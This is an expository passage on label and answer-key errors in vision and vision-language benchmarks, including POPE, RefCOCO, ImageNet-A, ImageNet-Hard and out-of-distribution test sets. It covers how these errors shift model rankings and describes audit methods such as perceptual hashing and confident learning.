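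The four detectors scored lower on COCO-ReM than on COCO for 11 of the 80 classes, including scissors, bowls and dining tables. They had learned to fill in holes and to count objects lying on a table as part of the table. ImageNet classifiers similarly learn to label some tigers as tiger cats.

### POPE and its borrowed answer key

Chatbots that accept images sometimes describe things that aren't there. POPE, a popular test of this fault, consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", with answers taken from COCO's labels. It uses 500 COCO images that each have labels for at least three classes. Each image comes with three questions about labelled classes, with the answer "yes", and three about unlabelled classes, with the answer "no". The test has three versions, whose "no" questions are about random classes, the classes most common in the dataset, or the classes that most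 often appear alongside those in the picture.

If COCO's annotators overlooked a person behind a window, POPE's reference answer to whether the image contains a person is "no", and a model that notices the person is scored as hallucinating. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked how often such errors occur. Two people looked at all 500 images and agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

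| POPE's answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random classes | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", common classes | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", classes that often appear together | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Missing labels cause wrong "no" answers, but wrong "yes" answers are several times as common. COCO's annotators overlooked people in the background and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw, but most of the 80 classes are absent from any given picture, so a question with the answer "no" is rarely about an object they missed. The wrong "yes" answers come from lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled "motorcycle", parsley labelled "broccoli", and a mouse and keyboard labelled "laptop".

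The 9.3% rate is surprisingly high, given that the expert who checked 200 of COCO's labels for Penquitt and colleagues found only 3% certainly wrong. POPE includes one question about a class per image, however many objects of that class there are. A photograph of twelve people and a scooter, with only the scooter mislabelled, could therefore supply one correct "yes" and one incorrect "yes", even though twelve of its thirteen labels are correct. Rare and easily confused classes thus have more influence on POPE than on a count of boxes.

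*PVFH-Bench* (2026), a more recent test of the same kind, has fewer errors but the same imbalance. A manual audit of a sample confirmed 95.3% of the objects listed as present and 99.1% of those listed as absent.

Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × correct "yes" / (2 × correct "yes" + wrong "yes" + wrong "no")

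This table shows the average over the three versions for six of the models, with their ranks in brackets:

| Model | Share of "yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE | F1 on RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Llama) | 52.2% | 89.3% (7th) | 89.8% (16th) |
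| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The 17 models form 136 pairs, and 66 of those pairs changed order. That is almost half, about as many as a random shuffle would reverse. Guo's correction reversed only 3–4% of pairs on ImageNet-Hard, where far more labels were wrong.

The difference is that most of POPE's errors are wrong "yes" answers. As with ImageNet, wrong labels distort a ranking when some models match them more often than others, and a model that readily answers "yes" will match most of POPE's errors. InternVL2.5-78B says "yes" less readily. By the original key, it wrongly answered "no" to 254 of the 1,500 "yes" questions. After the correction, only about 78 of these mistakes remained, because most of the other questions had a wrong or debatable answer in the key. InternVL2.5-26B went from 98 such mistakes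 to 12, a drop of 86 compared with about 176 for the 78B model.

Conversely, the original answer key hid some of the mistakes that POPE is meant to catch. On the version with random classes, the number of objects that InternVL2.5-26B wrongly reported rose from 60 to 111 under the revised key, and it nearly doubled for most other models too.

POPE's ranking was easy to change for two reasons. Only 4.4 points separated first place from last, and F1 depends on the share of questions whose answer is "yes", which fell from 50% to about 43% after the correction. But the ranking changes similarly under plain accuracy. InternVL2.5-26B drops from 3rd to 13th, and InternVL2.5-78B rises from 4th to 1st.

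Dropping the ambiguous questions also matters, because they outnumber the mislabeled ones. Whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear" depends on the definition, and COCO's annotators weren't consistent. A model that answers "yes" for teddy bears loses its credit for them in RePOPE, even though it made no clear mistake.

### Phrases and boxes in RefCOCO

RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg also reuse COCO's boxes as answers. The model reads a phrase such as "far left person" and draws a box around the object it describes. The answer counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is above 0.5. RefCOCO+ avoids words for location, and RefCOCOg has longer phrases.

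Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, went through the validation and test items of all three by hand. They looked for typing errors, phrases that don't fit the object, and inaccurate boxes, then removed the faulty items and retested several models. CogVLM-Grounding had the highest score on every set:

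| Test | Items | Faulty | CogVLM, all items | CogVLM, faulty items removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 21,586 | 14% | 92.44% | 94.58% |
| RefCOCO+ | 21,373 | 24% | 88.55% | 91.43% |
| RefCOCOg | 14,498 | 5% | 90.67% | 92.36% |

All the models gained between 1.6 and 3.1 points, and their order stayed the same on each test.

A gain of under 3 points is small for a test with 24% faulty items. CogVLM scored 88.55% on RefCOCO+, which would have been very unlikely if the answers to those items had been unusable. Based on the counts and scores, it got about 80% of the faulty items right according to the original labels. Even OFA-L, without fine-tuning on the dataset, got about 68% of them right. Most of the faults must therefore be mild, like the phrase "right teddy bea", which is missing a letter but still identifies the object. RefCOCOg has the fewest faulty items, but they seem to be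 more serious, since CogVLM got only 56% of them right.

So the 14%, 24% and 5% aren't comparable with the label error rates for ImageNet, which count only labels that name nothing in the image. The people who wrote the phrases also introduced many of the faults, and only the inaccurate boxes can come from COCO. Researchers still use the three tests. *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) reports scores on them and cites the labelling errors as one reason the scores can't reach 100%.

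### Other answer keys for image questions

By late 2026, audits of image question-answering tests were routine enough that *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) treats checking for label errors as an established method and builds it into the evaluation software. Not all the faults these audits find are inherited from older labels.

*SAFIRE* (2026) is a new benchmark, with its own questions, that tests how well models understand pictures of fire and smoke. A manual audit of 2,800 multiple-choice questions found errors in 12.9%, mostly ambiguous references to part of the picture, mismatched meanings and inconsistent answer formats. Models scored between 1.3 and 5.4 points higher on the corrected questions than on the full benchmark, and ranked in broadly the same order. The corrected questions are only part of the full set, so some of the difference could be because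 they are easier.

In tests with short written answers, the key can be right and still cause errors, because the scoring program compares the model's answer with a list of accepted strings. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) had a language model reread the answers that the official scoring had marked wrong and decide which ones meant the same as the key:

| Test | Share of "errors" that were acceptable | Points added to the score |
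|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photographs) | 28–48% | 7.5–10.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 21–32% | 3.4–6.1 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 19–46% | 1.4–2.9 |

The ranges cover different models. DocVQA gains less partly because its scoring already gives credit for answers spelled almost the same as the answer key. On the machine-written part of ChartQA, at most 4% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable.

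These corrections can only raise a score, because the judge reviewed only answers that the official scoring had rejected. The judge also read only text, so it could compare an answer with the key but couldn't check the key against the picture. The study therefore measures how incomplete the lists of accepted answers are, but provides little evidence of how many listed answers are false.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark of questions about long documents, has a similar limitation. Its makers reviewed questions that one system had answered confidently and got entirely wrong. This finds mistakes in the answer key efficiently but can't show how common they are, and the makers say the overall error rate remains unmeasured. They left about 95 counting and listing questions unchanged, although a capable system disagreed with the key, because they couldn't prove the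 key wrong.

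## Derived benchmarks and benchmarks built from model failures

POPE takes its answers from COCO, and many newer image classification tests similarly depend on ImageNet. Some reuse its validation images and labels. ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise, blur, snow and other damage to the images to measure how much accuracy a model loses. If a tiger is mislabelled as a tiger cat in ImageNet, every damaged copy has the same wrong label. A derived set can also add new defects. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *ImageNet-Hard* that ImageNet-C's images were cropped to the centre before being damaged, so some copies no longer show the labelled object.

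Other test sets contain new pictures but keep ImageNet's class list:

- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs from all 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, all of which chosen models got wrong.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 cartoons and other artistic renditions from 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white drawings from all 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet has photographs of household objects in unusual positions, and some of its classes correspond to ImageNet's.

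New pictures don't help when classes overlap, because a new photograph of a portable computer still has to go under either "laptop" or "notebook". ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R avoid much of this problem through a careful choice of 200 classes. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues left groups such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house" out of ImageNet-A. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, notes that annotators would have struggled to tell drawings of Norwich terriers from those of Norfolk terriers.

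ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R also use the same kind of labelling task as ImageNet, so they carry the same risk that workers accept pictures from a similar class. For ImageNet-R, Mechanical Turk workers looked through Flickr results for searches such as "lighthouse cartoon" and selected the images that showed lighthouses.

### Lower bounds from two models that agree

Nobody has relabelled most of these test sets in full, so Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors from the answers of two models, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2. They chose these two because they tend to make different mistakes, so when both give the same answer and it differs from the label, it is reasonable to suspect the label.

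But the two models are sometimes wrong together. To allow for this, the researchers took the ImageNet validation images on which the models agreed and compared the shared answer with the corrected labels. It was wrong for 4.74% of them. On ImageNet-V2, the models agreed on 6,801 images, and their answer differed from the label for 11.15%. If they are wrong together as often as on ImageNet, the rest of the disagreements are label errors:

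(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 ≈ 436 images

| Test set | Images on which the models agree | Answer differs from label | Models wrong together on ImageNet | Estimated wrong labels | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 6,801 of 10,000 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 of 7,500 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 of 30,000 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 | 1.5% |
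| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 of 50,889 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 of 18,574 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 | 2.3% |

(The ImageNet rate varies because the researchers used only the classes that each test set contains.)

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out every image on which the models disagree. The figures are lower bounds only if the models behave the same way on the new pictures as on ImageNet, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do.

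Models should share more mistakes on harder images. ImageNet-A contains images chosen because models fail on them, and the two models agree on fewer than half. If both were wrong on 10% of the images they agree on, instead of 2.57%, the estimate would fall from 433 to 170.

The two error rates also come from different kinds of label. ImageNet's corrected labels list several objects for many images, whereas the newer sets generally have one label per image. If both models answer "printer" for a cluttered desk labelled "computer mouse", the answer counts as correct on ImageNet but as a sign of a wrong label on ImageNet-V2, even though the label is only incomplete. This matters less for ImageNet-A, whose makers looked for images with a single class.

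Human checks suggest that the lower bounds hold for at least two of the sets. Guo reports that an independent relabelling of ImageNet-V2 rejected 11.9% of its labels, well above the lower bound of 4.4%. For ImageNet-A, one annotator who saw no model predictions found wrong labels on 10% of 140 images (95% interval 5% to 16%).

Volkov and colleagues also conclude that derived benchmarks amplify ImageNet's errors, because the models' answers differ from the labels 1.7 to 5.8 times as often on these sets as on ImageNet. But the ImageNet rate counts only model mistakes, while the rates for the derived sets also include label errors, so the ratio can exceed 1 even if a derived set has no more wrong labels than ImageNet. ImageNet-V2's 11.9% is about the same as the rate for ImageNet itself.

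### The accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2

Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 to find out whether years of testing on the same validation set had produced models that overfit its images. Every model they tested did worse on the new set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet-large, the most accurate on the original images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

The ranking hardly changed. PNASNet-large came third on the new images, and the model that had been fourth came first. A straight line fits the scores closely:

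new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% accuracy on the original set gets about 68.6% on the new one, and a model with 70% gets about 57.5%. The later, more accurate models lost slightly less than the earlier ones, although they should have lost the most if researchers had been overfitting to the old images.

The researchers suspected that their images were simply a little harder. At least ten workers had judged each candidate image, and the share who ticked it, its selection frequency, turned out to have a large effect. They assembled three test sets from the same Flickr candidates and removed incorrect images by hand:

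| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of ImageNet's images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first row shows the test set now called ImageNet-V2. ImageNet's validation images averaged 71% in the same experiment, so the new images should have been about as easy, which left the 11.8-point drop unexplained.

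### Noise in selecting the images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) propose an explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would tick an image, and choosing images by that estimate introduces a bias.

They compare this to sorting two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of ordinary coins. If you flip each coin ten times and, from the ordinary pile, keep only those that land heads every time, the two groups have identical records. But if you flip them again, the ordinary coins land heads only about half the time.

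ImageNet's images had already passed one round of selection, while the Flickr candidates were mostly of lower quality. If eight of ten workers select a Flickr candidate, that result is more likely to overstate its true selection frequency than the same result for an ImageNet image. Matching Flickr candidates to ImageNet images by measured frequency therefore produces a new set with lower true frequencies than ImageNet's.

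In a simplified model, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has the intended quality, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered candidates. Here n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. With α = β = 2, as in the researchers' illustration, 29% of the set would be no better than the unfiltered pool with ten workers per image, and 9% with forty.

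To test the explanation on the real images, the researchers had 40 new workers judge each one. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, so ImageNet-V2's 2-point advantage became a deficit of almost 5 points. The same effect appears in the original data, where repeating the matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

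They then estimated what the drop would be if the true frequencies matched. Reweighting ImageNet-V2 by the new measurements reduced the drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from forty workers still contain some noise, and two statistical corrections for it reduced the drop to 4.6 and 3.6 points. Their main estimate is 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the frequency distributions, and the researchers name two effects that could explain more of the drop. First, some workers select more images than others, regardless of content. Second, two groups of workers, years apart, had approved ImageNet's images and may have understood the task differently, while only one group had approved ImageNet-V2's.

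The correction also weakens an argument by Recht and colleagues, because the slope of the line falls to 1.01 ± 0.09 and no longer shows that better models lose less accuracy. It doesn't show that they lose more either, so there is still no sign of the overfitting that Recht and colleagues were looking for. Wrong labels probably explain little of the drop, since the two sets have similar error rates.

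### How a failure screen collects wrong labels

ImageNet-V2's makers tried to keep the difficulty the same, while ImageNet-A's makers wanted a harder test because ordinary ones had become too easy to reveal models' weaknesses. They used a failure screen, which keeps the images that chosen models get wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 pictures for the class "dragonfly". They discarded a picture if either of two ResNet-50 classifiers recognised it in any of ten crops or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This left 8,925 pictures. They then limited how often any one misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear pictures from these by hand.

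A model also counts as failing when its prediction is right but the label is wrong. Guo measured how often this happens by screening ImageNet's validation images for model failures and using ReImageNet to identify the wrong labels.

Suppose a pool has N images and a share π of them have wrong labels. A screen keeps a share f of all images and a share c of the wrongly labelled ones. It therefore keeps fN images, of which cπN are wrongly labelled, and the error rate among the survivors is:

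θ = cπN/(fN) = πc/f

The error rate rises whenever c is larger than f, that is, whenever wrongly labelled images survive more often than the average image.

Guo's strictest screen keeps an image only if 66 supervised classifiers all get it wrong. In the whole pool, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. The screen keeps 1,892 images, or 3.8%, and 61% of those have wrong labels. Rearranging the formula gives:

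c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038/0.111 ≈ 21%

The share of correctly labelled images that survive is (1 − θ)f/(1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.038/0.889, or about 1.7%. For every 1,000 images in the pool:

| | In the pool | Kept by the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 111 | 23 |
| Correct label | 889 | 15 |

A wrongly labelled image is about 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one. About 26% of all survivors are correctly labelled but still not what a benchmark builder wants, because they show several labelled objects and a model may fail by naming another one. Only 11% are correctly labelled, show a single class and are misclassified by all 66 models.

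A strict failure screen is thus quite good at detecting label errors. When Guo instead selected the same number of images by taking those whose labels the 66 classifiers gave the lowest probability, 58% had wrong labels, almost as many as with the screen.

### Where the fitted curve works

Milder screens collect fewer errors. Keeping the images that a single ResNet-50 gets wrong retains about a quarter of the pool, and 28% of those have wrong labels. Across 462 screens that varied the number of models and the number of crops each model saw, one curve describes the results with an average error of 1.4 points:

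θ ≈ 1.3 × π × f^(−0.47)

The error rate rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the share of surviving images halves. Guo mostly used separate versions of the curve to make predictions for different kinds of screen.

The predictions were good for models not used in the fit. The average error was 2.4 points both for screens made from 22 image–text models and for screens made from 14 models with very large training sets. Guo also applied the screening rules of two published benchmarks to the validation images. ImageNet-D, a set of generated images, kept only those that four models got wrong. Under this rule, 41.4% of the validation images kept had wrong labels, against a prediction of 41.5%. Under ImageNet-Hard's rule, 53.6% did, against a prediction of 47.3%. All these tests used the same validation images as the fit, so they don't show whether the curve also works for new images.

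A test on VQA v2 uses new data. In this benchmark, ten people answered each question about a photograph, and the most common answer is the official one. Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than five of the ten people had given it. For example, only two people gave the official answer, "dissecting worm", to a question about what a man is doing.

In a sample of 50,000 questions, 19% had a disputed answer. Of the 13.4% that six models all got wrong, 66% had a disputed answer. The ImageNet curve predicted the disputed shares for 27 such screens with an average error of 1.6 percentage points. The size of the error depends partly on the scoring. It rose to 7.9 points under VQA's usual rule, which accepts any answer that at least three people gave. A disputed answer indicates that people disagree, but doesn't prove that there was a mistake.

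### Where the curve fails

ImageNet-A's rule left a far smaller share of wrong labels than the curve predicted. The benchmark's 200 classes account for 10,000 of ImageNet's validation images, and 6.5% of those are mislabeled. When Guo applied the rule to these 10,000 images, 2.3% remained. Of the remaining images, 24.1% were mislabeled, while the curve predicted 60.4%.

The reason is that ImageNet-A's models could choose only among 200 classes. With all 1,000 allowed, the same rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels, within 4 points of the prediction. Removing 800 possible answers prevents many mistakes on both correctly and wrongly labelled images. In the formula, f falls to a third of its value and c falls from about 30% to about 9%, so θ hardly changes. The 200-class screen keeps fewer images, but it isn't any better at picking out wrong labels.

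On CIFAR-10 the curve was too low, with an average error of 10.1 points across all the screens. About 0.8% of the test labels disagree with the most common human answer, but about half the images that passed the strictest screens had wrong labels, including 7 of 13 in one case. Good classifiers make so few mistakes on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images that mislabelled ones make up much of what remains as the screens get stricter.

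The same happened with ImageNet-V2:

| Screen | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 27% | 27% |
| At least 50 of 66 classifiers fail | 43% | 33% |
| All 66 fail | 67% | 46% |

The measured values come from the human relabelling. When Guo used the verdicts of two AI models instead, the prediction for the strictest screen was 5 points too high. The curve is therefore a useful warning for a new pool of images, but a benchmark builder who wants a reliable error rate has to check a sample of the images that remain after screening.

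### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard as released

The images in a published benchmark have usually also had some manual checking. This seems to have worked for ImageNet-A, since the 10% error rate that Guo's annotator found is no higher than ImageNet's. However, the annotator marked 60 of the 200 images as unclear, so the true error rate could be from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of those 60 have wrong labels.

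ImageNet-Hard contains many more errors. Taesiri and colleagues started with images from several ImageNet-style test sets and kept the 13,925 that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 resized and cropped versions. They deleted 295 that were obviously unusable, including a black picture from ImageNet-Sketch labelled "great white shark". The first author then looked at every image and flagged 3,133 as doubtful, and the team removed 2,280 of those after students voted on them. Finally, they removed 370 images from overlapping classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980.

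About half of the images in ImageNet-Hard come from ImageNet, so Guo could look up their corrected labels. Of 5,464 images, 1,772 (32%) have no correct label among the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts. On 697 of them, ReImageNet's annotators found no ImageNet class. Taesiri and colleagues had estimated 14.7% label noise for the whole benchmark, but they don't describe how they inspected the images. Among 143 images from the other half, Guo's annotator found wrong labels on 41%. Many of the worst cases are from ObjectNet, whose labels record what the photographer placed in front of the camera, so some of these labels may be correct even though the object is unrecognisable.

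The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from how people checked them. ImageNet-A's makers had learned the classes and chose a few clear pictures from a long list. ImageNet-Hard's makers kept every image that one person had not flagged, and someone who glances at a picture of a snake will rarely notice that it is mislabeled as a near-identical species.

Selecting images that a model gets wrong biases a benchmark against that model, even if every label is correct. The CLIP model used to select ImageNet-Hard's images scores 1.9% on them, while AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 7.3%, even though CLIP scores 75% on ImageNet and AlexNet 56%. The bias extends to similar models. A version of the same CLIP model that accepts larger images scores 2.0%, and none of 68 OpenCLIP models reaches 16%, whereas EfficientNet-L2 reaches 39%. Comparisons between supervised classifiers and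 image–text models on ImageNet-Hard therefore partly reflect the use of an image–text model to select the images.

### Lenient and strict scoring

How much ImageNet-Hard's wrong labels affect scores depends on whether the original labels still count as correct. Guo's lenient rule adds the corrected classes to the accepted answers but keeps the original label, even if it is wrong. The strict rule accepts only classes that ReImageNet's annotators found in the image and excludes images in which they found none. Both rules accept several answers for an image with several objects.

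These are the results for the best of 103 models:

| Rule | Images | Original answers | Corrected answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5,464 | 62.5% | 70.5% | +8.0 |
| Strict | 4,767 | 64.3% | 65.3% | +1.0 |

The model gains credit for about 440 images under either rule, but under the strict rule it also loses credit for about 400 images where its prediction matched a wrong label. The 95% interval for the gain under the strict rule runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so the gain could be zero.

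Lenient scoring can never lower a score. It can show how many of a model's apparent mistakes were unfair, but it overstates accuracy. On about half of the 697 images that show no ImageNet class, the model still gave an answer the benchmark accepts, and lenient scoring counts all of these answers as correct.

The ranking barely changes under strict scoring (Kendall's tau of 0.93) and changes even less under lenient scoring (0.95). The CLIP model used to screen the images rises only from last place to 101st of 103 under lenient scoring, because correcting the labels doesn't restore the easier images that the screen removed.

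Correcting labels can change a conclusion without changing the models' ranks. Researchers often measure effective robustness, the difference between a model's accuracy on a difficult test and the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score. On the full ImageNet-Hard set, the 22 image–text models scored on average 3.7 points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with lenient corrections. But AI models made many of those corrections, choosing from options that an image–text model had helped to suggest. On the half with human corrections, the average rose from 12.5 points below the prediction to 8.4 points below.

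Removing the wrong labels still leaves a difficult test. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 whose original label is the only one in both ReaL and ReImageNet. The average accuracy of 36 other models was 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on the full validation set.

### Familiar objects in tests of unfamiliar images

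Out-of-distribution detection needs test images that show none of the classes a model has learned. For ImageNet models this is hard to arrange, because 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets and counted how many show an ImageNet class after all:

| Test set | Images with an ImageNet class |
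|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy version | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard version | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the whole class overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay". In other cases the class is new, but the picture contains an object from an ImageNet class, such as a zebra among the "striped" textures.

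A common score is the false-positive rate, the share of supposedly unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. A detector that rejected every truly unfamiliar image in Species but accepted 95% of the familiar ones would still have a false-positive rate of 0.57 × 0.95, or about 54%.

This penalises better models. One picture shows a flying fox, a kind of bat that is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A strong model confidently identified the oranges, which counts as a false positive. A weaker model was credited with a success because it classified the bat as a squirrel monkey with such low confidence that the detector rejected the picture.

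Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar pictures that contaminated their samples and retested two detection methods on a strong model. One uses the model's highest class probability, and the other measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. The false-positive rate fell by 25.6 points for the first method and 33.2 for the second on Species, and by 19.6 and 26.3 on Places. The familiar pictures had therefore made the second method's advantage look about 7 points smaller than it was.

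ImageNet-O was built from model failures. It contains images from the larger ImageNet database that are labeled as outside the 1,000 standard classes but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. If an image does contain an object from the assigned class, the model's confidence is justified. Still, ImageNet-O has a lower share of images with objects from the standard classes than several unscreened sets from the same database, perhaps because clear images were also selected by hand.

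Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, to replace these sets. They inspected every image themselves and dropped doubtful cases. Researchers have since used NINCO alongside the older sets, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark.

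## Finding the defects

An audit usually starts with automated checks for damaged files, duplicates and misnumbered classes. To find wrong labels and missing bounding boxes, an auditor needs a model to flag possible errors and people to check them. To estimate the error rate reliably, the auditor also needs a random sample.

### Files, metadata and duplicates

A manifest lists every file in a benchmark with its label and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's bytes. Recalculating the checksums reveals missing, extra or altered files, but not files that were already damaged when the organisers wrote the manifest. Some benchmarks don't have a fixed list. Northcutt and colleagues had to publish index files for Caltech-256 and QuickDraw, because without a shared numbering it is hard to match corrected labels to the right pictures on another computer.

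The next step is to decode every file completely. Opening a file often reads only its header, which gives the width and height, so a photograph with its lower half missing can seem fine. Some decoders fill the gap with grey and give only a warning, so the auditor should treat warnings as failures. The first few bytes show the file's true format. A JPEG starts with the bytes FF D8, and a PNG starts with the byte 89 and the letters "PNG". Comparing these bytes with the filename extensions would find the PNG that ImageNet stores as ".JPEG".

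The auditor can then list each image's width, height, colour mode, brightness and sharpness and look for extreme values. (The same list serves to test whether file properties alone predict the labels.) DataEval's *Data Integrity*, a guide to a toolkit for checking datasets, describes several ways to set the limits. The simplest flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean, but an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. Suppose ten images have widths of 480, 490, 495, 500, 500, 500, 505, 510, 520 and 5,000 pixels. The mean is 950 and the standard deviation 1,350, so the widest image lies just under three standard deviations away and passes. A more robust version uses medians:

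modified score = 0.6745 × |value − median| / median distance from the median

Here the median width is 500 and the median distance from it is 7.5, so the widest image scores about 405, far above the usual limit of 3.5. A high score only means that someone should look at the image, which may be a good panorama.

Counting the images in each class takes seconds and exposes empty or incomplete folders. ImageNet's validation set, for example, should have exactly 50 images per class. In a detection benchmark, the auditor should also list the images without bounding boxes, since annotators may have skipped them. Counting the images won't detect folders in the wrong order, because every class still has the right number.

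Exact duplicates have identical checksums, but detecting near duplicates requires a perceptual hash, a code that changes only slightly when the image does. The difference hash, for example, shrinks the image and records whether each pixel is brighter than the one to its left. A row with brightness values 10, 40, 35 and 80 gives the code 1-0-1, and so does the same row made 20 units brighter. Two images whose codes differ in only a few places are probably versions of the same image. A rotated or mirrored copy gets a different code, so DataEval also offers a version of the hash that compares all eight orientations.

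Perceptual hashes fail when the changes are larger. In *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) added rotated, flipped, padded and blurred copies to STL-10, a set of small photographs. They then ranked all pairs of images by similarity and scored the rankings with average precision, which is high when the true duplicates come first. A perceptual hash scored below 0.1%. Their own method, SelfClean, compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images, and scored 43.7%. Using SelfClean, they estimated that 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, consists of near duplicates, often because several web pages had used the same illustration.

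The auditor needs to search within the training and test sets and also compare them with each other. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images alone form about 1.25 billion pairs, so people can inspect only the highest-ranked ones.

### A known model's score

The last of the easy checks is to run a public model on the benchmark and compare its score with the published one. Guo did this for 31 ImageNet models and got within half a percentage point of the published accuracy every time. A wrong class order, a different resizing filter or a large group of missing files would usually produce a bigger gap.

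Half a point on ImageNet is 250 images, though, so overall accuracy can still look acceptable if an evaluator misnumbers a few classes. The accuracy for each class is therefore worth checking too, because a misnumbered class will score close to zero. Neither check finds wrong labels, because the published score was computed with the same labels.

### Confident learning

The 2021 survey of ten test sets used confident learning to flag suspicious labels. This method, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang describe in *Confident Learning* (2019), needs only the labels and a model's probability for each class.

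The probabilities for an image must come from a model that has not trained on it, since a model that has might have memorised the label. The usual solution is cross-validation. The auditor divides the images into, say, four parts, trains a model on three, uses it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeats this until every image has a prediction.

Suppose six images have these labels and probabilities:

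| Image | Given label | Tiger | Tiger cat | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tiger | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | tiger | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | tiger cat | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | tiger cat | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | leopard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 6 | leopard | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each class gets its own threshold, the average probability that the model gives the class on images with that label:

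- tiger: (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80
- tiger cat: (0.80 + 0.10)/2 = 0.45
- leopard: (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65

An image counts as a likely member of a class if its probability reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. Image 4 reaches the threshold for tiger, although its label is "tiger cat". Images 2 and 6 reach none and are left out. This gives a table of given against likely labels:

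| Given label | Likely tiger | Likely tiger cat | Likely leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tiger cat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| leopard | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Because some images dropped out, each row has to be scaled up to sum to two, the number of images with that label. The rows become 2-0-0, 1-1-0 and 0-0-2. One image in six lies off the diagonal, so the estimated error rate is 1/6.

The final step is to rank all the images from lowest to highest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Image 4 comes first with 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75, followed by image 6 with −0.10. Because the predicted number of errors in the table is one, the auditor flags only image 4.

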